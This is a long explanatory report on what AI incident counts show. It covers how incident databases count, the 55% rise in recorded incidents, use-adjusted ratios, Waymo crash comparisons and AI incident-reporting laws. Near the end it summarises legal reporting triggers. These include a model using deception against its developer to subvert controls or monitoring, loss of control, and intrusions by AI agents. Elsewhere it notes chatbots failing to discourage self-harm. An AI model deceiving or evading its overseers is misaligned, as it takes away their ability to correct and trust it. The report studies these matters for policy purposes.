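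The test gives 4.7 for the en route centres' 353 and 489 errors, so chance would be a plausible explanation only if errors came in batches of about six. It gives 11.7 for the national jump in the same year. The test could not settle the FAA's dispute with its auditors, which was about reporting.

A significant result shows only that at least one factor affecting the count probably changed. Reported collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States rose from 1,770 in 1990 to 9,463 in 2012, an increase far too large to be chance. Reporting was voluntary, and Guzzetti cited a 2009 study for the FAA which concluded that people reported only 39% of strikes. If that share still applied in 2012, about 24,000 strikes occurred that year. There could have been just as many in 1990 if people had reported only 7% of them. Without an estimate of the reporting share in 1990, we cannot tell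 from the two totals how much of the increase came from more strikes and how much from more reporting.

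## Does the rise in public AI incident tallies show worse control?

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI, gives these figures and describes incident records as one way to track how responsibly people use the technology. It also reports that the monthly count from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026.

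Both AI incident tallies draw mainly on news reports, so they would also rise if journalists wrote more about AI or if editors worked faster. The AI Index describes the incidents as "reported" or "documented", but a reader could still easily conclude from the rise that companies are losing control of their AI systems.

### How three databases count

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, covers alleged harms and near harms involving an AI system. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that the database records public allegations and does not independently judge every claim. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) notes that a risk alone does not qualify as an incident, because something must have happened. Anyone may submit a news article or other public document, and editors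 review it and group all reports of the same event under a single entry.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is a "hazard". A near miss therefore counts as an incident in the AI Incident Database but as a hazard in the OECD monitor.

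The OECD monitor also finds its cases automatically. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that the monitor processes articles in four-day windows. If a newspaper returns to a story a week later, the monitor may count the same event as a second incident.

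AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, is a third public list. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public as "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". As in the AI Incident Database, anyone can submit a case and reviewers check it before publication, but AIAAIC also lists controversies. One entry, about scientific journals that published papers with AI-written introductions, would not meet the OECD's definition, according to Agarwal and Nene. In May 2024 AIAAIC listed 905 cases and the AI Incident Database 657.

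The totals have since grown. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues combined the September 2026 versions of all three databases, screened the OECD's records for actual harm and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, fewer than the OECD monitor alone had listed earlier in the year.

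Stanford HAI says that it relies mainly on the AI Incident Database for its "reliability and stable incident records", but that the totals are continually updated, even for earlier years. If a lawsuit in 2026 reveals a harm from 2024, the total for 2024 goes up. If the figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the same download, incidents from 2025 had less time to be added, and the rise is probably larger than 55%. If the 233 for 2024 is an older figure, the current total for that year may be higher and the rise smaller. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes the series for general readers, repeats the warning about updates and adds that the true number of incidents is probably higher.

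The OECD's incident counts from before and after November 2024 may not be comparable. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a separate method for incidents the monitor featured before that date. Unless someone has since reprocessed the older articles, a chart from 2020 to 2026 combines counts made by two different methods.

### One event, several counts

In late December 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, let users create sexualised images of real women and minors. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, the British media regulator opened an investigation, and xAI restricted the image tools.

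At that rate Grok would have produced about 160,000 images a day, and each could have harmed the person it showed. The AI Incident Database would probably count the episode as one incident, or as a few if its editors gave particular victims separate entries. The editors proposed the term "variant" in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* because some AI systems produce many incidents. The OECD monitor might record separate incidents for the first reports, the government bans, the British investigation and xAI's new limits, if those stories appeared more than four days apart. AIAAIC could list the episode as an incident or a controversy. The same event could add one, four or 160,000 to a total, depending on the counting rule. The coverage may also have contributed to the OECD monitor's record high in January 2026.

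Mengesha and colleagues show how much these rules can matter. They searched the databases for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI Incident Database had two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six were about individual people, three described safety tests and three were general stories.

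Incident databases differ in coverage even after researchers remove duplicates. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

### From a harm to a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a public database. The lending example below is adapted from theirs, and the others are invented.

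| Filter | What must happen | A harm that stops there |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone is able to notice the harm | A lender's software marks down people from certain postcodes, but each applicant sees only their own refusal |
| Attribution | Someone recognises the part AI played | A man sends money to a caller who sounds like his daughter, and never learns that the voice was synthetic |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | A chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, and the patient deletes the conversation |
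| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A company's AI software wipes a client's files, and the two settle the matter privately |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A local paper covers a wrongful arrest in a language that none of the contributors read |
| Scope | The report fits the definition | A researcher gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, but nobody makes it |

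In the terms used for aviation and medical devices, detection and attribution make up the detection share, and recording, disclosure and capture make up the reporting share. The last filter is the incident definition.

A harm enters the database only if it passes all six filters, so small changes in their pass rates compound. If each filter let through half of the cases that reached it, 1.6% of harms would enter the database. If each then let through 54%, the count would rise by 59% with no change in the number of harms. The actual count rose by 55%, from 233 to 362.

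Public incident tallies are also more likely to include some harms than others. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user may go viral and bring a public apology from the company, so it will probably get an entry. A biased credit model in a country where few people speak English might run for years and be replaced without any journalist writing about it. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and prominent cases.

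### Why 233 became 362

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the rise. If incidents occur independently, the difference of 129 has a standard error of about 24, which puts it more than five standard errors from zero. Chance could explain the rise only if incidents came in batches of about seven, and the editors already merge reports of the same event.

Press attention must explain some of the rise. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that it partly reflects more media scrutiny of AI. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025 while reports of harmful interactions with chatbots rose, which counts against a uniform increase in attention. But journalists also move from one subject to another, and a reporter who wrote about biased hiring software in 2021 may have been writing about chatbots in 2025. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and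 hazards reported by the media* sorts stories into 14 themes and finds that some took a growing share of coverage while others declined or came and went.

The rise in the OECD monitor's count doesn't settle the question, because the two databases probably draw on many of the same news stories. A survey of business leaders by the AI Index and McKinsey is more independent of the press. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations said they had had an AI incident. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, according to Stanford HAI. This suggests that incidents really did increase within affected companies, though the companies may also have got better at noticing them. The survey gives no sign that more companies were affected.

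The tally could also rise because the database's scope has widened. The short definition of an incident has stayed much the same, but the AI Incident Database says it accepts or rejects reports according to a "growing rule set". Richards and colleagues note that it does not strictly define harm and asks contributors only for a "plausible argument" that harm occurred. Editors could therefore accept more borderline cases without changing the definition. One test would be to give today's editors a sample of submissions from 2024, with the dates hidden, and see how many they accept.

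The count also depends on how many editors there are and how much time they have. By May 2024, Atherton had submitted 149 of the 657 incidents, and the top seven submitters, counting all anonymous reports as one submitter, accounted for more than 70%. Contributors told the database's staff that they mostly submit articles they happen to read. If one of the busiest contributors went on leave for six months, the count could fall noticeably.

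The database's growth roughly shows how fast its editors add incidents. It went from 657 incidents in May 2024 to 962 in March 2025, or about 30 a month. By the time Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 in 2026, it had been growing by 32 to 38 a month. Additions therefore sped up by a quarter at most, much less than the 55% rise in the yearly figures. The two can differ because the yearly figures appear to depend on when an incident happened, not on when editors added it. Editors added 305 incidents in the ten months to March 2025, more than the 233 recorded for all of 2024, so they were probably entering some older ones as well. If they later spent less time on old incidents and more on new ones, that change alone would have raised the 2025 figure.

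### Dividing by use

People used AI far more in 2025 than in 2024, so the incident count needs to be divided by the amount of use. No single measure of use covers chatbots, driverless cars, facial recognition and deepfakes (videos that use AI to imitate real people), so the table divides the same rise in incidents by four possible measures. The user figures come from Mengesha and colleagues, and the message figure comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

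| Measure of exposure | Growth from 2024 to 2025 | Change in incidents per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Daily messages to ChatGPT | 5.8 times | −73% |
| Weekly users of ChatGPT (approximate yearly averages) | 2.6 times | −41% |
| Monthly users of Character.AI, a chatbot service popular with teenagers | 1.6 times | −3% |
| People whom a scammer could target | Almost unchanged | About +55% |

Someone can lose money to a cloned voice without using a chatbot, so the number of chatbot users is the wrong measure of exposure to that harm. In one of their examples, Mengesha and colleagues instead divided voice-clone fraud by the population at risk, although they considered this a weak measure. They would have preferred to use the number of people scammers tried to deceive, but nobody knows that number because scammers don't report failed attempts.

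Trout and colleagues made a broader attempt as part of a proposal for insuring AI. Their incident index averages four series, each scaled to equal 1 in 2023: entries in the AI Incident Database that involve recent general-purpose or generative AI, lawsuits over such systems, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on harmful content and banned accounts. Their usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Google Gemini users, messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that AI models process, and business spending on model access, which counts double.

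By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. The researchers then recalculated the ratio, leaving out one or two series at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, leaving only the developers' own figures. In that version the incident index rose to about 146 times its starting value, partly because most of the developers' figures for 2023 were missing.

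The researchers call their finding "directional but not definitive". Three years are too few to establish a trend, and the incident index mixes actual harm with misuse that companies stopped. The usage index mostly reflects consumer use, while the report is mainly about businesses. Companies also have a reason to keep their AI failures quiet. A falling ratio doesn't measure how severe the worst incidents are. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI risks being insurable.

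Dividing news reports by use has another problem, because reporting has limited capacity to grow. If incidents had grown as fast as ChatGPT messages, the AI Incident Database would have needed about 1,350 for 2025, nearly as many as it had collected in its entire history by mid-2026. Newspapers were not going to print almost six times as many stories about AI accidents, and the database's editors could not easily have processed them. The ratio would therefore have fallen even if AI had become no safer to use. The 44 versions of the ratio that fell don't solve this problem, because most of them still rely on news reports or lawsuits, which also have limited capacity to grow.

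For self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by estimating harm without news reports. They multiplied the number of Americans using chatbots each week by 0.15%, the share of ChatGPT users who, according to OpenAI, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then applied OpenAI's assessments of how often its models give undesirable responses in difficult conversations of this kind, which were roughly 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. They estimated 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

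On these estimates, total harm grew by a factor of 1.7 while use tripled, so chatbots became safer per conversation. But the estimated number of conversations is part of both figures and cancels out when we divide harm by use. The change in harm per conversation therefore reflects only the average share of undesirable responses, which fell from 60% to 33%. That share comes from one company's assessment of its own models, which the researchers extended to every other company's chatbots. They gave a weight of 59% to harm per conversation having fallen while use rose, 10% to both having risen, and 32% to the evidence being too uncertain to tell.

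### Whose controls failed?

Some incidents happen because an AI system makes a mistake and others because a person uses it to do harm. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the entries in the AI Incident Database by cause and type of harm. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year, as did the share caused on purpose. The share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Video, voice and image generators now account for about half of the reported incidents. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious use have increased eightfold since 2022.

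MIT calls these patterns indicative because the language model makes errors and the reports are voluntary. The number of system failures can also rise while their share of incidents falls. For example, if they had gone from 40% of 233 incidents to 30% of 362, their number would have risen from 93 to 109.

Growth in fraud raises the incident count without showing that AI systems became less reliable. In March 2025 the Chinese actor Jin Dong spoke out about scammers who used deepfake videos of him to persuade fans, mostly older women, that they were in a private relationship with him. Some sent money. The video software did not malfunction, though its developer might have blocked imitations of real people, the social media company might have removed the fake accounts, and a bank might have questioned the payments. Clumsier videos would have fooled fewer people, so better technology can increase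 the number of incidents.

Often nobody can tell whose safeguards to examine. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer, according to Booth. Atherton explained that reports of a scam on Facebook or Instagram name Meta, which owns both, but not the AI tool the scammers used.

System failures are easier to trace but may still involve several controls. At a high school near Baltimore in 2025, an AI weapons detector flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The detector's maker was responsible for the false alarm. Jiao and colleagues attribute the severity of the outcome to the procedure around the detector, which did not require a person to confirm the alarm before police responded.

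Some entries do describe a weakened safeguard. Stanford HAI recounts that in July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler shortly after an update relaxed its safety filters. The evidence that control got worse is the update and its timing, and it would be just as strong if the database had recorded only ten incidents that year.

The rise from 233 to 362 is therefore weak evidence that controls on AI got worse. Total harm probably did increase, because use grew so much and people found more ways to commit fraud with AI. Each use probably became more dangerous for some types of system and less dangerous for others, but the yearly totals do not separate the types. Driverless cars are one of the few types for which incident counts can be compared with a direct measure of activity, the number of miles driven.

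### What the databases are for

The people who built these databases could fairly reply that they never set out to measure how well anyone controls AI. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) states that the aim is to make similar incidents less likely. The founders took inspiration from aviation, where investigators learn from single accidents without a representative sample of flights.

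A few entries in an incident database can reveal a kind of harm that existing controls would miss. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of girls at their school into fake nude images. The girls had never used the app, so warnings to users or parental controls on their own phones would not have protected them. Jiao and colleagues conclude that controls should cover the people in the pictures, for example by checking their consent before the software generates an image. That argument does not depend on how many such cases the database contains.

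The databases have been less useful for explaining why systems fail. News reports rarely contain enough technical detail for an engineer to avoid the same mistake, and the AI Incident Database has no investigators of its own. Its editors began recording developers' and users' public responses in 2023, but Richards and colleagues found responses to only 5.8% of the new incidents. They cite one unusually thorough study, which identified 24 sources of risk in the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. That level of detail was possible because official investigators had published their reports.

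Mengesha and colleagues also defend the databases as a minimum count of harms. Most AI harms go unreported, so even a list with some duplicates probably understates the total. This argument is reasonable for most kinds of harm, but the minimum can be too low to be useful. For self-harm in 2025, the cleaned OECD records contained four cases of harm, while the researchers themselves estimated 4 million harmful conversations.

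## What do driverless-car crash reports show that other AI tallies cannot?

A press-based database includes a driverless-car crash only if a journalist writes about it, but the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report such crashes since 2021, under its Standing General Order. For one company, Waymo, the leading US operator of paid robotaxi rides, researchers can also compare the reports with the miles its cars drove and with human drivers' crashes in the same cities.

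### What companies must report

The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving in at least some conditions, though a person may supervise it during testing. A Level 2 driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout.

Only the companies named in the order have to report, and there were 106 of them when NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) appeared in May. They must report certain crashes on public roads if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if the system switches itself off at the last moment. They must also report alleged crashes without waiting to verify them. Failing to report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

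NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed the thresholds and deadlines on 16 June 2025. The table compares the new ones with those from 2023. Each row applies only if no row above it does.

| What happened | Before 16 June 2025 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital for treatment | 1 day | 5 days |
| A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 1 day | 5 days |
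| An airbag deployed | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing | 5 days | 5 days for automated driving; no report for driver assistance |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly, automated driving only | Same |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | Monthly, automated driving only | Same |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | Monthly, automated driving only | No report |

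NHTSA said it designed the $1,000 damage threshold for reporting to filter out many cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated car. If a driver bumps a stopped robotaxi and does $600 of damage, the robotaxi company no longer has to report it, even if a passenger has a sore neck but does not go to hospital. The change could therefore slightly reduce counts of crashes with any injury.

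The amendment also changed the mix of reported crashes. Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes, and in 20 of them the robotaxi hit the other vehicle. If the new limit removes 40 of the other 80 from the reports, those 20 make up 33% of reported crashes instead of 20%, even though the fleet's driving hasn't changed.

NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the order unchanged. The order runs until April 2028, and the agency plans to make it a permanent regulation.

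### Fewer reportable crashes, more reports

The new limit must have kept some crashes out of the monthly count, but the count still rose because the fleets were growing so fast. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found 828 separate crashes between mid-2021 and the end of 2024, or about 20 a month, and 1,622 between January 2025 and August 2026, or about 81 a month. Jang removed updates, duplicates and out-of-scope events from 3,773 filings, which left 2,450 crashes. Since June 2025 only one company has normally had to report each crash, so the number of filings could fall even if the number of crashes did not.

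Miles driven rose faster than reported crashes. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 automated-driving incidents in NHTSA's data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. The industry association's cumulative mileage figures imply that vehicles drove about 26 million miles in the year to June 2024 and 75 million in the following eleven months.

Waymo's figures give a rough measure of the change in reports per mile. Jang counted 455 Waymo crashes without a human operator between 2021 and 2024, when its driverless cars covered about 50 million miles, or about nine crashes per million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counted 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026 and estimated 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million. The new limit probably explains part of that fall, and better driving, different roads or differences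 in the two studies' methods could explain the rest. To isolate the limit's effect, researchers would have to apply the new rules to the old reports.

### Who finds out about a crash

A robotaxi company owns its cars, and their cameras and sensors record almost any contact. A company that makes driver assistance systems has usually sold the car. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that such a company may not hear about a crash unless the owner contacts it, and that the owner may not mention that the system was on. Some cars transmit detailed data almost immediately after a crash, while others record little about whether the system was in use. Ranking carmakers by their reports could therefore penalise those whose cars transmit the most data, just as the invented Operator A looked worse than Operator B because it noticed and reported more.

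Comparing the two technologies by their crash reports is also unreliable. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year for automated driving and 3,704 for driver assistance, even though millions of vehicles have Level 2 driver assistance. Automated driving produces more reports from far fewer cars because its reporting threshold is lower and its crashes are better detected. Companies have also sometimes reported crashes under the wrong technology.

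The order also does not require companies to disclose how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. Some commenters on the order in 2026 wanted NHTSA to collect mileage. The agency refused, saying that the order was an early-warning system, not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. That is reasonable if the purpose is to find defects, but outsiders can therefore calculate a crash rate only for companies that voluntarily publish their mileage.

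A company can detect a crash and still not report it fully. NHTSA has a consent order with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, over its reports under the agency's crash-reporting order. The agency checks reports against police records, news stories and complaints, which makes it harder for a company to leave out a serious crash.

### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage, but researchers still have to make its crashes comparable with those of human drivers. People often don't tell the police about a scraped bumper, while Waymo may have to report one to NHTSA.

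The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers, left out crashes that a person would not normally report. Its researchers read the accounts of 736 automated-driving crashes on public roads and judged that only 22% were likely to be reportable to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). That left 64 crashes by driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles.

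The human benchmark was based on 900,509 police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles driven in the same places and years, according to Collision Repair Mag. It excluded freeways because Waymo did not use them at the time. Human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles and Waymo had 1.28, or 68% fewer. If people failed to report some crashes they should have reported, the true human rate was higher and Waymo's advantage larger.

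Deciding which crashes people would report takes judgement. Jang used a language model to apply a similar test and classified 27% of crashes as definitely or possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 22%. If Waymo's count of 64 crashes rose in the same proportion, its rate would be about 61% lower than the human rate. The written accounts also leave out important facts. The model classified 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed as unreportable because the company's account did not mention the airbag.

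Waymo publishes its own comparisons with human crash rates on surface streets in the cities where it operates. Its published method raises the police-reported human injury rate by dividing it by 0.68, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, an 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

### How the threshold changes the result

Waymo reported 82% fewer crashes with any injury over 170.7 million miles. Waymo says that by June 2026 its driverless cars had covered about 271 million miles, with 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 95% fewer involving serious injury or death. The table compares these results with those from the IIHS study, and with the result of comparing all of Waymo's reports to police reports of human drivers' crashes.

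| Crashes counted | Miles | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Difference | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Waymo reports, against human police reports | 50 million | 455 | 203 | 124% more | Not a fair comparison |
| Police-reportable on both sides | 50 million | 64 | 203 | 68% fewer | 60% to 76% fewer |
| Any injury | 171 million | About 120 | About 680 | 82% fewer | 78% to 85% fewer |
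| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 271 million | About 78 | About 435 | 82% fewer | 78% to 86% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 271 million | About 3 | About 58 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% fewer |

The approximate counts are calculated back from Waymo's percentages and its estimates of how many crashes it avoided. For crashes causing any injury, the counts also depend on the assumption that the rate in Waymo's June 2026 update, 13 crashes avoided a week, held for earlier miles. The ranges account for chance in Waymo's count but not for uncertainty in the human benchmark, so the real uncertainty is greater.

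The first two rows cover the same company, years and miles. Waymo looks more than twice as dangerous as human drivers when researchers count every report for Waymo but only police reports for human drivers, and about two-thirds safer when they apply roughly the same threshold to both.

Waymo's advantage also seems to grow with crash severity, although the other rows cover different periods. A 2024 study that Jang summarises avoids that problem. Over the same 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate was 55% lower for police-reported crashes and 80% lower for crashes with a reported injury. Waymo may be better at avoiding severe crashes than minor ones, but its advantage could also look smaller at low thresholds because people fail to report some minor crashes.

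A higher threshold makes Waymo and human drivers easier to compare but leaves fewer crashes to count. With about three serious crashes, Waymo's true rate could be from 1% to 15% of the human rate. One more serious crash would have lowered the headline reduction from 95% to 93%. The reduction in airbag crashes is smaller but more precise, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone complains of pain or calls the police.

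Injury counts have another problem, because robotaxis often drive with nobody inside. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. The driverless figure was 44% when someone was in the car. Empty cars reduce the number of people hurt, but that benefit would disappear if the cars always carried passengers, so it shouldn't count as evidence of better driving.

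### What makes the comparison possible

The comparison works because researchers know Waymo's mileage, the company notices nearly all its crashes, and there is a benchmark for human drivers that counts the same outcome. The AI Incident Database has none of these for chatbots or deepfakes, and even other driverless-car companies lack some of them. IIHS judged that Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes and Zoox had 10, but without their mileage, nobody can tell which company was safer.

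The same outcome can also mean different things for a robotaxi and a private car. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. The automated car was usually the one hit, often while stationary, so greater damage is unlikely to explain the difference. Robotaxi companies tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, even if it has little damage. Using tow-aways to measure severity would therefore make robotaxi crashes look more severe than they were.

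Some comparisons don't need mileage. In the more severe rear-end crashes, Jang found that driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers were equal. This supports the finding in *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS paper, that Waymo's rate of rear-ending other vehicles was 91% lower than the human rate. But a company could have a favourable mix of crashes and still crash too often, so the mix can't replace a crash rate.

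### Company data, chosen roads and rare deaths

Waymo wrote many of the studies that favour it, which is a fair criticism. Outside researchers chose the crashes and built the benchmark for the IIHS study, though they relied on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. They found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to Streetsblog (2026), almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Insurance claims provide another check, since other people have a financial reason to file them whatever Waymo reports. A 2024 study compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers in the same postcodes and also found substantial reductions.

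Waymo also limits its cars to urban roads that it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Comparing them with human drivers in the same cities is a reasonable way to account for this, but it doesn't show how the cars would perform on rural roads or in heavy snow.

Results also vary between cities. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog points out that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistent police reporting. If the city's police record fewer minor crashes, human drivers there will look safer than they are. The rate in Austin was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there. Average human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance, which is too few for a meaningful comparison.

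The same caution applies when small numbers favour the company. Waymo said that its cars had no crashes causing serious or fatal injuries in Atlanta, and that human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. Human drivers would have had a 30% chance of having no such crashes. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate there could be as high as two and a half times the human rate.

Waymo's cars have not driven enough miles to judge deaths separately. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had about three in Waymo's 271 million miles, if city streets were as deadly as other roads. Even halving that risk would not show up clearly in such a small count. Waymo's record on serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it does not rule out a rare fault that kills people in situations its cars have rarely encountered.

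### Failures without a crash

Even an accurate crash count leaves out dangerous driving that does not end in a collision. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and NHTSA told driverless-car companies to keep their vehicles out of the way of emergency crews.

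NHTSA has declined to add near misses to the order because of the extra work for companies. If a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus and no child steps out, the company has nothing to report under the order, even though the car failed to stop as it should to protect children. The agency has to learn about such failures from complaints, news stories or its own investigations, and how often they happened may remain unknown.

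## Would the AI reporting laws and developers' disclosures give better evidence?

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents to the government. A developer may know about a failure long before any journalist does, so these laws could fix some of the problems with incident counts based on press reports. But most of their triggers require death, injury or other serious harm, and they probably do not cover the intrusions by AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

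### What the European Union requires

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that this definition leaves out near misses. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks as one aim of the reporting duty, but the definition usually requires harm to have happened first. A breach of fundamental rights is a partial exception, because a system can break data protection law without causing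 anyone a measurable loss.

The European Commission's *Article 73*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, applies the reporting duty only to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers report to the authorities of the country where the incident happened. If they built the system on their own general-purpose model, they report instead to the Commission's AI Office, which is now the sole supervisor of such systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

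It is unclear when the reporting duty will start to have a practical effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. However, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Digital Omnibus amendments of July 2026 postponed the rules on which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The postponement doesn't directly affect Article 73, which is in a different chapter, but there may be no high-risk systems for it to cover until the classification rules apply.

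Even then, the AI Act's total will not include every death that high-risk AI causes. If the AI is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A death caused by an AI-controlled infusion pump would be reported to the device regulators instead. The same exemption applies to some other providers that already have equivalent reporting duties. This avoids duplicate reports.

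Article 55 of the Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act treats as posing a systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for these reports. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, the deadline most relevant to an AI agent that breaks into someone's computers. But the duty in the Act still depends on the definition of a serious incident, so a developer could argue that a breach without serious harm doesn't qualify. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't cover incidents involving these models.

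### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
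- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Deception is the only reporting trigger that requires no harm, and it doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

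These thresholds leave large gaps. If thieves steal the weights of a model that could help them make a biological weapon, the developer does not have to report the theft until someone is hurt, and by then it may be unable to connect the injury to the theft. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) says that property damage would also trigger the reporting requirement, but it cites the definition in the law's whistleblower provisions, and the definition that governs reporting does not mention property damage. If an AI agent stole $900 million from a bank without hurting anyone, the loss would also fall below the financial threshold for a catastrophe.

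New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same four triggers as California's but a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days. The New York deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, while California's runs from when the developer "discovers" the incident. This difference may matter more than the shorter deadline, because a developer in California could investigate for two months and argue that it had not yet discovered an incident, while New York's law would require a report within three days of the first convincing evidence. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor had proposed California's terms and that legislators won the stricter ones.

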